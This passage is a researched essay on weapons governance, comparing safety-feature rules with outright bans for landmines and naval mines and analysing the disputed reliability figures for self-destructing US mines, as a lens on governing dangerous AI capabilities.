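# Safety features or a ban: how landmines and other weapons were governed, and what that suggests for dangerous AI capabilities

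## The choice between making a weapon safer and forbidding it

When a weapon keeps harming people it wasn't aimed at, governments can require its makers to build it more safely, or they can forbid it. The clearest test of that choice was the landmine, an explosive charge that lies on or under the ground until a person or vehicle sets it off. By the early 1990s, mines left over from old fighting were killing and maiming civilians in Cambodia, Mozambique, Afghanistan and dozens of other countries. The United States had built mines that blow themselves up or go dead after a set time, and argued that these made a total ban unnecessary. Most of the world's governments disagreed, and in 1997 they concluded a treaty that forbids all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct.

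The same two options now exist for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Developers offer safeguards, and some of their critics want prohibitions. Weapons treaties provide several decades of experience with both.

### What mines are for

Armies lay mines mainly to slow an attacker. A minefield breaks up an advancing force and channels it towards ground that artillery, tank guns and aircraft can hit. Soldiers have to watch the field and keep it within range of their weapons, or the enemy will clear a path through it.

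An anti-vehicle mine (older texts say anti-tank) holds 2 to 9 kilograms of explosive and takes roughly 100 to 300 kilograms of pressure to set off, so a person can usually walk over it unharmed. An anti-personnel mine is one that a person sets off by presence, proximity or contact. It holds 10 to 250 grams of explosive and takes 5 to 50 kilograms of pressure to set off, so a small child's weight can be enough. Some explode underfoot, and others throw out metal fragments when someone catches a tripwire. Armies often laid anti-personnel mines among anti-vehicle mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing the larger mines by hand. They also used them against infantry attacks and around their own camps. A few mines explode only when an operator sends a signal, and these fall outside the usual definition because a person decides when to fire them.

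These figures come from *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned because it could find no public analysis of whether the weapon worked. Its main author, Patrick Blagden, was a British Army brigadier who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance. He examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major role in the outcome. Minefields had delayed determined attackers but had never stopped one. The ICRC was not a neutral sponsor, since it had called for a ban two years earlier, but serving and retired officers from eight countries met to review the study and unanimously endorsed its conclusions. However, another group of military experts, at an ICRC meeting in January 1994, had also unanimously agreed that the mine was a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative.

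### Why mines kill after wars end

An ordinary mine has no mechanism that switches it off. Mines laid in Libya and Europe during the Second World War were still causing casualties fifty years later, when Blagden wrote. From the 1950s, manufacturers moved to durable, waterproof plastic casings, and some modern mines contain so little metal that electronic detectors can hardly find them. In the mid-1990s, a mine cost about $3 to buy and between $200 and $1,000 to clear.

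Armies are supposed to fence, mark and map their minefields, as NATO's rules require, but Blagden found few cases in which armies or guerrillas had followed the law or their own doctrine. Complying became harder from the 1960s, when armies could deliver large numbers of scatterable mines by rocket, artillery or aircraft. Troops who use these mines, which the treaties call "remotely delivered", know only roughly where the mines landed.

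Giannou (1997), medical coordinator of the ICRC's campaign against landmines, wrote in *Antipersonnel landmines* that soldiers were the majority of mine victims during most wars of the time, but that after a war most if not all victims were civilians and people clearing the mines. The mine works the same way in both periods, because a farmer ploughing a field ten years after a battle puts the same sort of pressure on the fuse as a patrol crossing it during the fighting.

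Mines do harm beyond the injuries they cause, because people stop using land they believe is dangerous. In 1999, Human Rights Watch published the first *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly survey by campaigning organisations. It describes a Mozambican village whose whole population, around 10,000 people, had left because of reports of mines. Deminers from Norwegian People's Aid worked there for three months in 1996 and found four mines. Safety features can do little about this kind of harm, since villagers cannot see whether a buried mine still works.

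### How large the harm was, and is

The best-known estimates of landmine casualties from the 1990s vary in quality. The ICRC estimated that mines killed or wounded about 2,000 people a month, or 24,000 a year, and that about 900 of each month's victims died. According to Giannou, the ICRC based this figure on records from hospitals and artificial-limb workshops, internal reports and extrapolation from published epidemiology. It believed the figure was conservative and said that nobody knew the true total. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's teaching text *Anti-personnel landmines* gives a similar estimate of around 26,000 victims a year.

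Estimates of the number of mines in the ground were much less accurate. Campaigners and officials spoke of 100 million, which Giannou listed among the "fictions" of the subject. Later surveys cut the figures sharply. The estimate for Kuwait fell from 7 million to 1.7 million after clearance teams had finished their work. The one for Egypt fell from 23 million to about 2 million after researchers noticed that an earlier count had apparently treated every kind of munition as a mine. Giannou thought the totals mattered little, because a square kilometre of farmland is lost to its owners whether it contains ten mines or ten thousand.

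Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in recorded incidents in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured; whether the other 44 survived is presumably unknown. About 84% of the casualties were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar, where both sides in a civil war lay mines, had 1,891 casualties, more than any other country for the third year running. Syria had 1,602, up by more than half, as people returned to their homes after the fall of the Assad government.

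The 6,929 figure is a minimum count of known cases, while the 24,000 figure is an estimate of all casualties, so comparing them directly would overstate the fall in harm at about 70%. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2004* (2004), for example, recorded about 8,065 casualties for 2003 but estimated that the real number was probably 15,000 to 20,000 a year. If researchers still missed cases at that rate, the true toll for 2025 would be roughly 13,000 to 17,000. This calculation is crude, and reporting may well have improved since 2003. A substantial fall since the mid-1990s still looks likely, but its exact size is unknown.

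The 2025 total also covers explosive remnants of war, which the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) defines as shells, grenades, bombs and other ordnance that failed to explode or was abandoned. A dud is a munition that failed to explode or destroy itself as designed, and the dud rate is the share of munitions that fail in this way. Duds pose much the same danger as mines to the people who find them.

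### Timers and batteries

Engineers have two main ways to limit how long a mine stays dangerous. A self-destruction mechanism blows up the mine after a set time. Self-deactivation happens when a part the mine needs, usually a battery, runs out, so that the mine can no longer work as designed. The legal definition of self-deactivation in UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* (1996), the text of a mine treaty, requires the part's exhaustion to be irreversible. Unlike self-destruction, self-deactivation leaves the explosive in the ground, inside an object that looks exactly like a live mine.

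A mine with both features is non-persistent, and a mine with neither is persistent. In the 1990s people called them "smart" and "dumb" mines. Human Rights Watch (2020), which has campaigned for a ban since 1992, objects to calling any mine "smart" or "safe". The objection has some force, because while a non-persistent mine is live, it injures a child as readily as a persistent one. This would be true even if the features always worked, although how often they fail is also important.

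### Three roles for a safety feature

Treaty negotiators and governments have used such safety features in three different roles, but people on both sides often argue as though there were only one.

A safety feature can serve as an alternative to a ban. The argument is that harm comes from a particular defect that engineers can remove, so a prohibition would deprive soldiers of a useful weapon for no benefit. The United States made this argument in February 2004, when it announced that it would keep persistent anti-personnel mines only for Korea, and would use them nowhere after 2010. DVIDS's *U.S. to Stop Using 'Persistent' Landmines After 2010*, a report from the American military's news service, quotes Lincoln Bloomfield, the State Department official who presented the policy. Bloomfield blamed the worldwide mine crisis on persistent mines that other armies and armed groups had used in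 breach of international rules. He expected self-deactivating mines to save civilian lives while letting the military keep a key defensive weapon. The US Department of Defense went further in 2020. It said its policy no longer needed to distinguish anti-personnel mines, which most of the world had banned, from anti-vehicle mines, because every mine in its operational inventory had safety features.

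Whether one accepts the argument depends largely on what one thinks is wrong with mines. A reliable timer solves the problem if it is that mines last for decades, but if it is that the victim sets off the weapon, whoever the victim is, a timer only shortens the period in which this can happen. According to the ICRC's study, self-destructing and self-deactivating mines were also unlikely to significantly reduce civilian casualties.

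A ban can also include a technical exception, which exempts products with stated safety features. American negotiators sought one for self-destructing and self-deactivating mines in the 1997 treaty but failed to get it. The treaty, reprinted in the National Academies Press' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, commits each member never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". It defines these mines by what sets them off, regardless of how long they last. Members may keep a small number for training in detection and clearance, and may hand mines over for destruction, but no design feature makes an anti-personnel mine lawful. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Eleven years later, the governments that banned cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over an area, did write a technical exception into their treaty.

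Finally, the law can permit a weapon on condition that it has certain safety features or that troops handle it in a certain way, as Amended Protocol II does. Scatterable anti-personnel mines must have both self-destruction and self-deactivation. Troops may hand-lay anti-personnel mines that lack those features, but normally only inside a marked area that soldiers monitor and that a fence or other barrier protects. They must clear the mines before they abandon the area, unless another state's forces take over that duty. The requirement for scatterable anti-vehicle mines is weaker and applies only "to the extent feasible".

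A ban with an exception and a rule that permits use on conditions both make a weapon's legality depend on its engineering, but they treat new designs differently. Under the ban, a new design is illegal until somebody shows that it fits the exception, while under the conditional rule it is legal unless it breaks a stated requirement. For example, a state bound only by Amended Protocol II may use a scatterable anti-personnel mine whose timer and battery both meet the 1996 standard. A member of the 1997 treaty may not, though it probably could have if the American exception had passed.

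### The treaties in order

Most of these rules developed from the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) or in reaction to it. The treaty has separate protocols for different types of weapons. Its members negotiate by consensus, so a single government can block a stricter rule.

| Date | Event | Treatment of safety features |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | States adopt the CCW, with a Protocol II on mines | Users of scatterable mines must either record where the mines are or fit each one with a mechanism that makes it inoperable |
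| May 1996 | CCW members adopt Amended Protocol II | Self-destruction and self-deactivation become conditions for many uses |
| 1997 | States adopt the Mine Ban Treaty in September, and 122 sign it in December | No exception for any safety feature |
| 2008 | States adopt the Convention on Cluster Munitions | A ban with a technical exception |
| 2025–2026 | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland leave the Mine Ban Treaty | Leaving frees them from its ban on mines with and without timers |

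The 1980 protocol was weak even by the standards of its time. It did not apply to civil wars, where most mine use took place, and it gave nobody clear responsibility for removing mines afterwards. The 1996 revision extended the rules to civil wars, made users responsible for clearance and required anti-personnel mines to be detectable. But it still regulates mines without banning them, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a page by the United Nations disarmament office. The lack of a ban disappointed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network that six non-governmental organisations had founded in 1992, and several governments that had come to share its aim. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, where no opponent could veto the result.

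The Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, had 166 members in late 2025 (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings*, 2025). The five departures and Lebanon's accession brought the number to 162. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have never joined.

### The same choice for AI

A similar choice arises for AI because the same abilities can be used for good and for harm. A model that explains virology to students may also be able to help somebody grow a dangerous virus. Its developer can keep the model in use and add an AI safeguard, a technical measure meant to stop it from giving dangerous help or acting dangerously. One example is a filter, a second program that scans requests and answers and blocks those that would help someone make a biological weapon. Other people would rather forbid the product. In October 2025 the Future of Life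 Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories would lift the prohibition only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it.

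## How self-destructing mines work and how often they fail

The American case against a total ban rested on the claim that mines could self-destruct so reliably that nobody would have to go back to clear them. Officials in Washington put the failure rate at one in 10,000 or lower, while the US Army's field manual gave a rate of two to five in 100. Both figures may be honest, because the people who produced them were probably counting different kinds of failure.

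### From launch to flat battery

American forces first tried self-destructing mines in Vietnam. According to the magazine Invention & Technology, the mechanisms were unreliable, and mines that should have been inactive injured a number of American soldiers. The military started a formal development programme in the early 1970s. Since then, the type it has used most in combat is the Gator, which is dropped from aircraft.

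One Air Force Gator bomb holds 72 anti-vehicle mines and 22 anti-personnel mines, according to the Army's mine-warfare manual, *FM 20-32* (1998). Each mine is a squat cylinder 12 centimetres across. After landing, the anti-personnel mine throws out eight trip wires that reach up to 12 metres. A pull of about 400 grams on any wire breaks an electrical circuit and fires the mine, whose fragments kill people up to 15 metres away. The anti-vehicle mine has a magnetic fuse that reacts to a vehicle passing overhead, and the mine drives a slug of metal up through the vehicle's floor. Artillery fires two similar types, the anti-personnel ADAM and the anti-vehicle RAAM.

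All US scatterable mines go through much the same sequence. A mine has to receive two signals at launch before it can arm. One is usually physical, such as the spin of the shell, and the other is electronic and also sets the self-destruct time. A short delay follows, two minutes for a Gator mine, so that the mines can come to rest and whoever delivered them can get away. Each mine then tests its own circuits, and the roughly 0.5% that fail blow up at once.

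The others stay active for four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, depending on the type and the setting. Each explodes at some point in the last fifth of that time, so a minefield set for four hours starts to destroy itself after 3 hours and 12 minutes, and one set for 15 days starts after 12 days. The timer lets the army that laid the mines send its own troops across the ground once the time has run out.

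If the timer fails, the mine should still be unable to fire once its battery runs down, because its fuse is electrical. The Bush administration's *Landmine Policy White Paper* (2004) says the batteries are designed to last 90 days. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), cites officials who gave a range of 90 to 120 days. This self-deactivation needs no separate mechanism, because a battery of this kind always runs down eventually. The white paper therefore calls it "impossible" for an activated American mine not to deactivate.

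### What stays on the ground

The number of mines that still work after both features have had their chance is:

working mines left = mines laid × share that fail to self-destruct × share of those that also fail to deactivate

Suppose an air force drops 100,000 mines, 2% of them fail to self-destruct, and one in a thousand of those keeps its power. That leaves 2,000 duds, two of which are still working mines. Governments that defend these mines prefer to quote the number still working, but deminers have to deal with all 2,000.

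The last share in the formula applies only to mines that have already failed to self-destruct, so it can differ from the rate for mines in general. If a timer stopped because the battery never delivered power, the mine is already inoperable and the backup can hardly fail. Anyone who multiplies two published failure rates is assuming that the two failures are independent.

Deminers cannot tell a deactivated mine from a live one, and a Gator mine still holds more than half a kilogram of explosive. In a 2020 mailing-list discussion, *It doesn't matter whether mines last weeks or decades?*, demining specialist Bob Keeley explained that to clear an area completely, deminers must search all of it, whether it holds one active mine or a hundred, and treat every neutralised mine they find as live. Human Rights Watch points out that the explosive in duds can also be reused in improvised bombs. The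 white paper counts it as an advantage of self-destructing mines that enemies cannot recover them for this purpose, but that is true only of the mines that explode.

Visible duds also keep people off the land, as Human Rights Watch (2004) argued. In the same paper it accepted that self-destructing mines are less dangerous to clear than ordinary ones, though just as slow and costly. By 2020 it was calling the work "just as dangerous". The earlier claim seems better supported, since a field should be safer to work in once most of the mines have exploded and most of the others have lost power.

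Self-destructing mines have a large advantage over persistent mines even on the critics' figures. If 5% of them fail to self-destruct, an army would have to lay twenty times as many to leave the same number in the ground, and most of those left would have flat batteries within four months. Human Rights Watch replies that armies do use scatterable mines in much greater numbers, because aircraft and guns can deliver thousands in a few minutes. An army could conceivably lay twenty times as many that way, but self-destructing mines would still compare favourably with a persistent minefield that stays live for decades.

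Neither feature protects anyone while the mines are live, and someone in a field set for 15 days also faces explosions at random times from the twelfth day. If the timer fails, a mine may stay live until its battery dies, and civilians often return to a war zone before then. Even the side that laid the mines can lose track of them. According to an Army report that GAO quotes, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions in the 1991 Gulf War without reporting or recording them. During the ground offensive, American units found themselves moving through Gator minefields they did not know about.

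### What the Pentagon tested

The Department of Defense told GAO that self-destruction works 99.99% of the time and self-deactivation more than 99.999% of the time. It based both rates on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines over 14 years, which left no live mines behind. According to the white paper, the tests covered shock, vibration, extremes of temperature and humidity, and exposure to salt and sulphuric acid. The white paper also reported that the self-destruct mechanism had never failed and concluded that its failure rate was too low to measure.

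By a standard statistical rule of thumb, when a run of tests produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of tests, with 95% confidence. For 67,000 tests, that is about 0.0045%, or one in 22,000. The tests therefore support the figure of 99.99% for mines like those tested, in conditions like those at the proving ground. Establishing 99.999% would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, so the Pentagon must have relied on what it knew about its batteries for that figure.

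The white paper makes its claim only for "activated" mines. A mine that breaks when it hits the ground, or never arms, is not activated, so its failure to self-destruct does not count against the claim. In the Gator tests that GAO describes, 99% of the delivered mines survived the impact. Of those, 97% of the anti-vehicle mines and 95% of the anti-personnel mines armed. So roughly 4% of the anti-vehicle mines and 6% of the anti-personnel mines never became active. In 2004, Human Rights Watch used a higher estimate of about 10% for mines that fail to arm.

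This may explain most of the difference between the Pentagon's rate and the Army's. *FM 20-32* tells soldiers that 2 to 5% of US scatterable mines "fail to self-destruct as intended" and that they must treat any mine they find after its self-destruct time as unexploded ordnance. Soldiers need to know how many mines will be left on the ground, regardless of whether the timers stopped or the circuits never switched on. For the mix of Gator mines that American aircraft dropped in 1991, the test results imply that 4.4% never became active, which is within the manual's range. However, the manual does not explain how the Army arrived at its figure, so the match could be a coincidence.

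Some bad results have causes other than mines failing to arm. The Pentagon gave GAO test records from after the Gulf War that document reliability problems in eight self-destructing systems. An Army study from July 2000 reported dud rates above 7% for RAAM mines with short timers and above 10% for those with long timers. The Army suspended one production lot of ADAM mines after the lot failed a test. It also suspended use of the SLAM, a small mine that did not explode at the selected time, and told soldiers never to approach one that had been armed.

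The most informative record concerns the Volcano, a system that scatters mines from trucks or helicopters. Of 564 mines, 66 failed. The failures included six mines that exploded early, one that exploded late, 24 duds that had not armed and one dud that could still explode. The Pentagon can fairly say that nearly all the duds were technically harmless, but one dangerous dud in 564 mines is about 0.18%, or eighteen times the official rate. A single case is too little evidence for an exact rate, but it shows that the problem does occur.

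American bomb-disposal procedure also allows for failures. A Pentagon expert told GAO that specialists wait 22 days before dealing with leftover Gator mines, based on the longest timer setting of 15 days plus 50 percent. They then normally blow up the duds where they lie, from a distance.

### The count in Kuwait

The United States made its largest combat use of these mines in the Gulf War. Its forces reported using 117,634, all scatterable and with timers. Aircraft dropped Gator mines on Al Jaber airbase in Kuwait, along the flanks of American units and around places in Iraq where missile launchers might be hidden. Marine artillery fired a few hundred ADAM and RAAM mines north of Al Jaber.

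After the war, Kuwait divided the battlefield into seven sectors and hired contractors to clear them. The sector around Al Jaber, about 3,100 square kilometres, went to an American company called Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS). It employed more than 500 people there, including about 150 retired US military bomb-disposal experts. In a 1993 report for the Army, CMS listed the American duds it had found, which included 1,977 scatterable mines and about 118,000 duds from cluster munitions.

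In 2002, GAO compared this count with the Pentagon's failure rate. If one mine in 10,000 fails, 118,000 mines should leave about 12 duds in the whole theatre of war. CMS had reported 165 times that number in one sector of one country. The percentages in the table follow from GAO's published figures.

| Type of mine | Reported used, whole war | Reported found as duds, one sector | Found as a share of used |
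|---|---|---|---|
| Gator anti-vehicle | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| Gator anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
| ADAM anti-personnel | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| RAAM anti-vehicle | 432 | 746 | 173% |
| All types | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |
| All types except RAAM | 117,202 | 1,231 | 1.1% |

The 1.7% share for all types is the number of duds CMS found in one sector of Kuwait divided by the number of mines used in the whole war, many of which fell in Iraq or in other parts of Kuwait. If CMS identified its finds correctly and the military counted its mines correctly, the real dud rate must have been higher.

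The RAAM row must be wrong, because 432 mines cannot leave 746 duds. Leaving RAAM out of both columns lowers the overall rate to just over 1%. The ADAM row also looks doubtful, although the Marines fired those mines in or near the CMS sector, so most of their duds would have turned up there. Without either artillery type, the Gator mines alone give a rate of 0.9%, still about ninety times the official rate.

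Some Pentagon experts suggested that American forces might have used many thousands more mines than they reported. Records from the war were incomplete, and the Army was unsure whether it had laid two minefields of an unknown type. Unreported use could explain the surplus of RAAM duds, but the total number of duds would still be too high for the 99.99% reliability figure to be correct. At that rate, the United States would have had to use nearly 20 million mines to produce 1,977 duds. It had only about 19 million worldwide and had taken 2.2 million of them to the Gulf.

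Opponents of mines still use the comparison. FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobbying organisation in Washington, says GAO found a failure rate 150 times higher than the Pentagon's. This goes further than GAO, which reported "a substantial inconsistency" between the official rate and the count and expressly drew no conclusions.

### The Pentagon's objections

The Department of Defense saw a draft in August 2002 and objected in a letter from Marshall Billingslea, a senior official. He called the CMS data questionable and said the company had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems, giving the 746 RAAM duds as his example. CMS had also reported evidence that someone had used mines to attack an aircraft, although mines are not meant for that. Billingslea complained that GAO had mixed up mines with other unexploded ordnance, and so implied a higher failure rate and more American casualties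 from mines than the evidence supported. He also wrote that a study of one war could not be an objective analysis of how useful mines are.

The Pentagon was right about the model names, at least. CMS had listed the 746 mines as M75s, but the Pentagon said its forces had fired no M75s, and *FM 20-32* lists the RAAM mines as models M70 and M73.

GAO answered that the Pentagon had criticised the count without offering another one. The official who managed the Pentagon's mine programmes had visited the clearance operation in 1992, where he saw unexploded American ordnance and judged the company's methods, training and record-keeping thorough and accurate. The CMS report contained photographs of ADAM and RAAM duds. A 1996 Army study had used the same CMS data to compare the cost of clearing duds with the cost of fitting better fuses. The Pentagon used the study's results to advise Congress on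 spending in a 2000 report, two years before it called the figures unreliable. GAO also noted that Kuwait paid CMS by the area it cleared, so the company gained nothing by inflating the number of duds.

The two sides disagreed less about casualties than the tone of the letter suggests. GAO reported that the military's records attribute 81 of 1,364 American casualties to mines, and none of those 81 to American mines. It added that the records were too confused to rule out some casualties from American mines, since one soldier had "hit a trip wire" in one document and "stepped on an Iraqi cluster bomb" in another. The study focused on a single war because the member of Congress who requested it had asked for that.

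Duds from cluster munitions outnumbered mine duds in the sector by about sixty to one, so if CMS staff had mistaken only 1 or 2% of them for mines, the error could account for nearly the whole count of mine duds. The figures for Gator mines give some reason to suspect an error. Aircraft had dropped more than three anti-vehicle mines for every anti-personnel mine, yet CMS reported four times as many anti-personnel duds as anti-vehicle duds. The difference in arming rates between the two types in tests is much too small to explain this.

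However, the people who identified the mines had spent their careers handling American munitions, and independent evidence supports their count. At the field manual's dud rate of 2 to 5%, the mines used in the war would have left between about 2,400 and 5,900 duds across Kuwait and Iraq, so finding 1,977 of them around a heavily mined airbase is plausible. The exact count is unreliable, but the dud rate in the Gulf War is much more likely to have been at least 1% than 0.01%.

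### Why a battlefield is harder than a proving ground

The Pentagon could not explain the Kuwait duds, but Army manuals cited by GAO contain several likely reasons. They say that self-destructing mines are less reliable on sand, vegetation, hillsides, snow and hard surfaces. Kuwait was very sandy, and Marines there noticed that the wind buried surface mines and uncovered buried ones.

Many of the problems begin when the mines land. They tend to break apart on concrete or asphalt, so one Army document calls them unsuitable for blocking roads. They may keep rolling on a slope, and ADAM and RAAM mines do not arm unless they settle within 30 seconds of impact. Between 5 and 15% of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges, and the higher figure applies in deep mud or snow. Rocks and plants can stop trip wires from spreading. A mine in snow may also sink at an odd angle and set off its own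 anti-handling device, which is meant to stop people from moving it.

The bomb that carries the mines can also fail. In 58 Gator tests, seven dispensers failed. A dispenser that does not open properly can affect up to 94 mines at once, so failures cluster. Most fields will have few duds and some will have many, so an average over thousands of mines is a poor predictor of how many duds a particular field has.

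Cold weather affects the timers. An Army technical manual, *TM 9-1345-203-12*, forbids soldiers to use one hand-armed mine, the M86, below −25°F (about −32°C). In such cold it may blow up within five minutes or later than programmed. According to the white paper, the Pentagon tested mines at low temperatures, so either the M86 was an exception or the tests did not include the coldest conditions in which a soldier might want to use a mine.

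A mine's age also affects how often it fails. The United States last made anti-personnel mines in 1997. Their batteries have a shelf life of 36 years and deteriorate chemically in storage, according to Human Rights Watch, which expects the stock to become unusable by the early 2030s. A weak battery should make a mine less likely to arm, which would mean more duds but fewer live mines. Tests on new mines, or on mines from well-kept depots, cannot measure this effect of aging.

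User error also causes failures. Some of the experts who spoke to GAO suspected that troops had used the mines incorrectly in 1991. In an official review of the war's lessons, officers wrote that commanders had been afraid to use mines, including scatterable ones, because they might kill their own soldiers. The officers blamed this partly on poor training. The commanders had access to the official reliability figures, but evidently these did not reassure them.

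### Six in a million

In January 2020, when the Trump administration allowed the use of non-persistent mines outside Korea again, the Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* gave a new figure: "only a 6 in 1 million chance" of an American mine being active after a set period. The statement includes neither test data nor the length of the period. Task & Purpose's *The US military can officially sow the Earth with land mines again* reports that the official Victorino Mercado tied the number to Gator mines at the press briefing. The article calls it simply the mines' "failure rate".

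This wording could be misread as giving the dud rate. The Pentagon's sentence estimates the final result of the formula, which is the share of mines still active after both the timer and the battery have had time to work. It doesn't say how many mines are duds. If six in a million were the dud rate, the 116,770 Gator mines dropped in 1991 would have left fewer than one dud.

The 2020 figure does not follow from the rates that the Pentagon gave GAO in 2002. Multiplying those rates gives one active mine in a billion, and the 2020 figure is about 6,000 times higher. The 67,000 proving-ground tests could not establish the figure on their own either, because that would take about half a million tests without a failure. The Pentagon may have had newer tests or a calculation based on the reliability of individual parts, but it published neither.

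The claim that six in a million mines remain active could still be true. If 2% of mines fail to self-destruct, as the field manual says, the claim holds as long as no more than three in 10,000 of those duds keep their power. That is reasonable to expect of a battery designed to last 90 days. The Kuwait count does not contradict it, because CMS recorded how many mines had failed to explode, not how many still had a charge. So after the first few months, the mines' safety depends almost entirely on the battery and much less on the self-destruct timer.

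However, a dud mine may still explode after its battery dies. CMS staff told GAO that they had seen what they took to be Gator duds explode in Kuwait more than a year after the war, long after the batteries should have died, with nobody near enough to set them off. They guessed that the desert heat was responsible.

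## Safety standards as law: the mine rules of 1907 and 1996

Some treaties permit a weapon only on condition that it makes itself harmless. Such a treaty has to specify how soon the weapon must stop working and, realistically, how many may fail to do so. Governments agreed on these figures for landmines in May 1996. A 1907 treaty had already applied the same kind of condition to mines at sea.

### One hour for a drifting mine

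Navies first used sea mines on a large scale in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and the mines still endangered ships after it ended. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, Britain proposed banning contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, from the open sea. According to a commentary quoted in *Naval mines* (Letts 2017), Britain wanted to preserve its naval dominance, and most other governments were unwilling to give up such an effective weapon. The conference instead adopted Hague Convention VIII, whose preamble says it was "impossible to forbid" these mines but desirable to restrict them.

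The first article of the 1907 rules, in the text the U.S. State Department put online, contains three safety standards. An unanchored mine must become harmless within one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

Drifting mines got the strictest limit because they go wherever the current takes them. Chatham House, a London policy institute, points out that they are the most likely to hit the wrong ship, including one belonging to the navy that laid them. The one-hour limit still let a retreating fleet drop them in front of its pursuers. An anchored mine could stay armed for as long as its cable held, although governments promised to "do their utmost" to make such mines harmless within a limited time.

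Germany, a great power, objected to the one-hour rule and preferred a temporary ban to this safety standard. It offered to forbid unanchored mines altogether for five years, but too few delegations accepted.

The standards allowed no failures, but the treaty set no fixed date for meeting them. Governments that did not yet own "perfected mines" of the required kind promised only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", so they could join and keep using old mines without breaking the rules. The treaty also applied only in wars in which every belligerent was a party to it.

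### Mines on the beaches

That last condition meant that the treaty never strictly applied in the First World War, because Russia, which was fighting from the first days, never joined it (Plotnikov, 2025, *International Law on Naval Mines*). Governments still judged each other's conduct by the treaty. On 23 August 1914 the British press bureau published an Admiralty statement, reprinted in *The Use of Submarine Mines* (1915), that accused Germany of scattering mines on ordinary trade routes and said that these mines "do not become harmless after a certain number of hours". Italy, then still neutral, protested to Austria in September after reports that floating mines had destroyed several Italian fishing boats.

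Britain was at war with the country it accused, so its statement is weak evidence about German mines. Mines that washed ashore in neutral countries are better evidence. *Peril from Drifting Mines*, a wartime newspaper report, gives the Dutch government's count of mines washed ashore by the spring of 1916. Of 918 mines, 484 were British, 175 German, 58 French and 201 of unknown origin. More than 500 others had reached the Danish coast of Jutland in two years. One British model, the Mark 3, broke loose so often that hundreds came ashore around the Belgian coast, according to the Flanders Marine Institute (VLIZ).

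A mine that washed up on a beach could still have complied with the treaty, which allowed mines to break loose as long as they then went dead. The Dutch army evidently did not trust them to. In 1917 it asked for artillery and engineer officers to dismantle mines on the South Holland islands. *De Eerste Wereldoorlog door Nederlandse ogen* (Kammelar, Sicking and Wielinga, 2007) reprints a later memoir of the work by one of the volunteers, J.J.L. van Zuylen. Either some of the mines were still live or nobody could tell which ones were, so people on the beach could not safely assume a mine was dead.

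The evidence for the Second World War is thinner. *Its Teeth Pulled*, a photograph printed in New Zealand's *Evening Star* in February 1940, shows Dutch soldiers dragging one of "many free mines" from the shore after experts had disarmed it. Levie's *Mine Warfare and International Law* (1972) concluded that the mining campaigns of both world wars amply showed how inadequate the 1907 controls were.

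By then the treaty was also out of date, because it covers only contact mines and navies had developed influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field or sound. Plotnikov argues that the treaty's principles now bind users of both kinds through customary law, but other lawyers doubt that the 1907 text can be read so broadly. Sweden later proposed a new protocol on naval mines but found little support.

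### What Amended Protocol II requires

On land, the 1980 protocol let users of scatterable mines choose between keeping records and using safety features. Amended Protocol II made both compulsory for scatterable anti-personnel mines. The United Nations' *Final Document* (1996), the official record of the negotiating conference, contains its full text. The safety features a mine must have depend on its target and on how troops lay it.

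| Mine | Required safety features | Main duties of the troops |
|---|---|---|
| Scatterable anti-personnel | Self-destruction and self-deactivation, within numerical limits | Record the area and number of mines |
| Hand-laid anti-personnel, outside a marked area | The same features and limits | Record the minefield |
| Hand-laid anti-personnel, inside a marked area | None | Fence, mark and monitor the area, and clear it before leaving |
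| Scatterable anti-vehicle | Self-destruction or a similar mechanism, with back-up self-deactivation, "to the extent feasible" and without numerical limits | Record the area and number of mines |
| Hand-laid anti-vehicle | None | Record the minefield |

Some of the categories have odd boundaries. Mines thrown less than 500 metres by a vehicle or other land-based launcher do not count as remotely delivered, so they come under the rules for hand-laid mines. Mines that spray fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees may go unfenced for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays close by and keeps civilians out. The definition of an anti-personnel mine covers only mines "primarily" designed to be set off by a person, which left it open to dispute whether mines with more than one purpose were included.

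A fence protects civilians only while soldiers maintain it, and the protocol releases an army from its duties of fencing and clearance if enemy action forces it off the ground. The side that captures the minefield must then protect civilians from it "to the maximum extent feasible". This rule is reasonable for soldiers under fire, but it leaves persistent mines in the ground when nobody may be watching them. Working timers would disable most of the mines, whoever held the field. The ICRC's study of past wars had found that few armies followed the existing rules on fencing and marking, so fences were probably less reliable than timers.

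### What the numbers allow

The protocol's Technical Annex sets the limits. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of being laid. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

Suppose an army scatters 118,000 anti-personnel mines, roughly the total number of mines of all kinds that American forces reported using in the 1991 Gulf War. If every mine activates, the limits allow:

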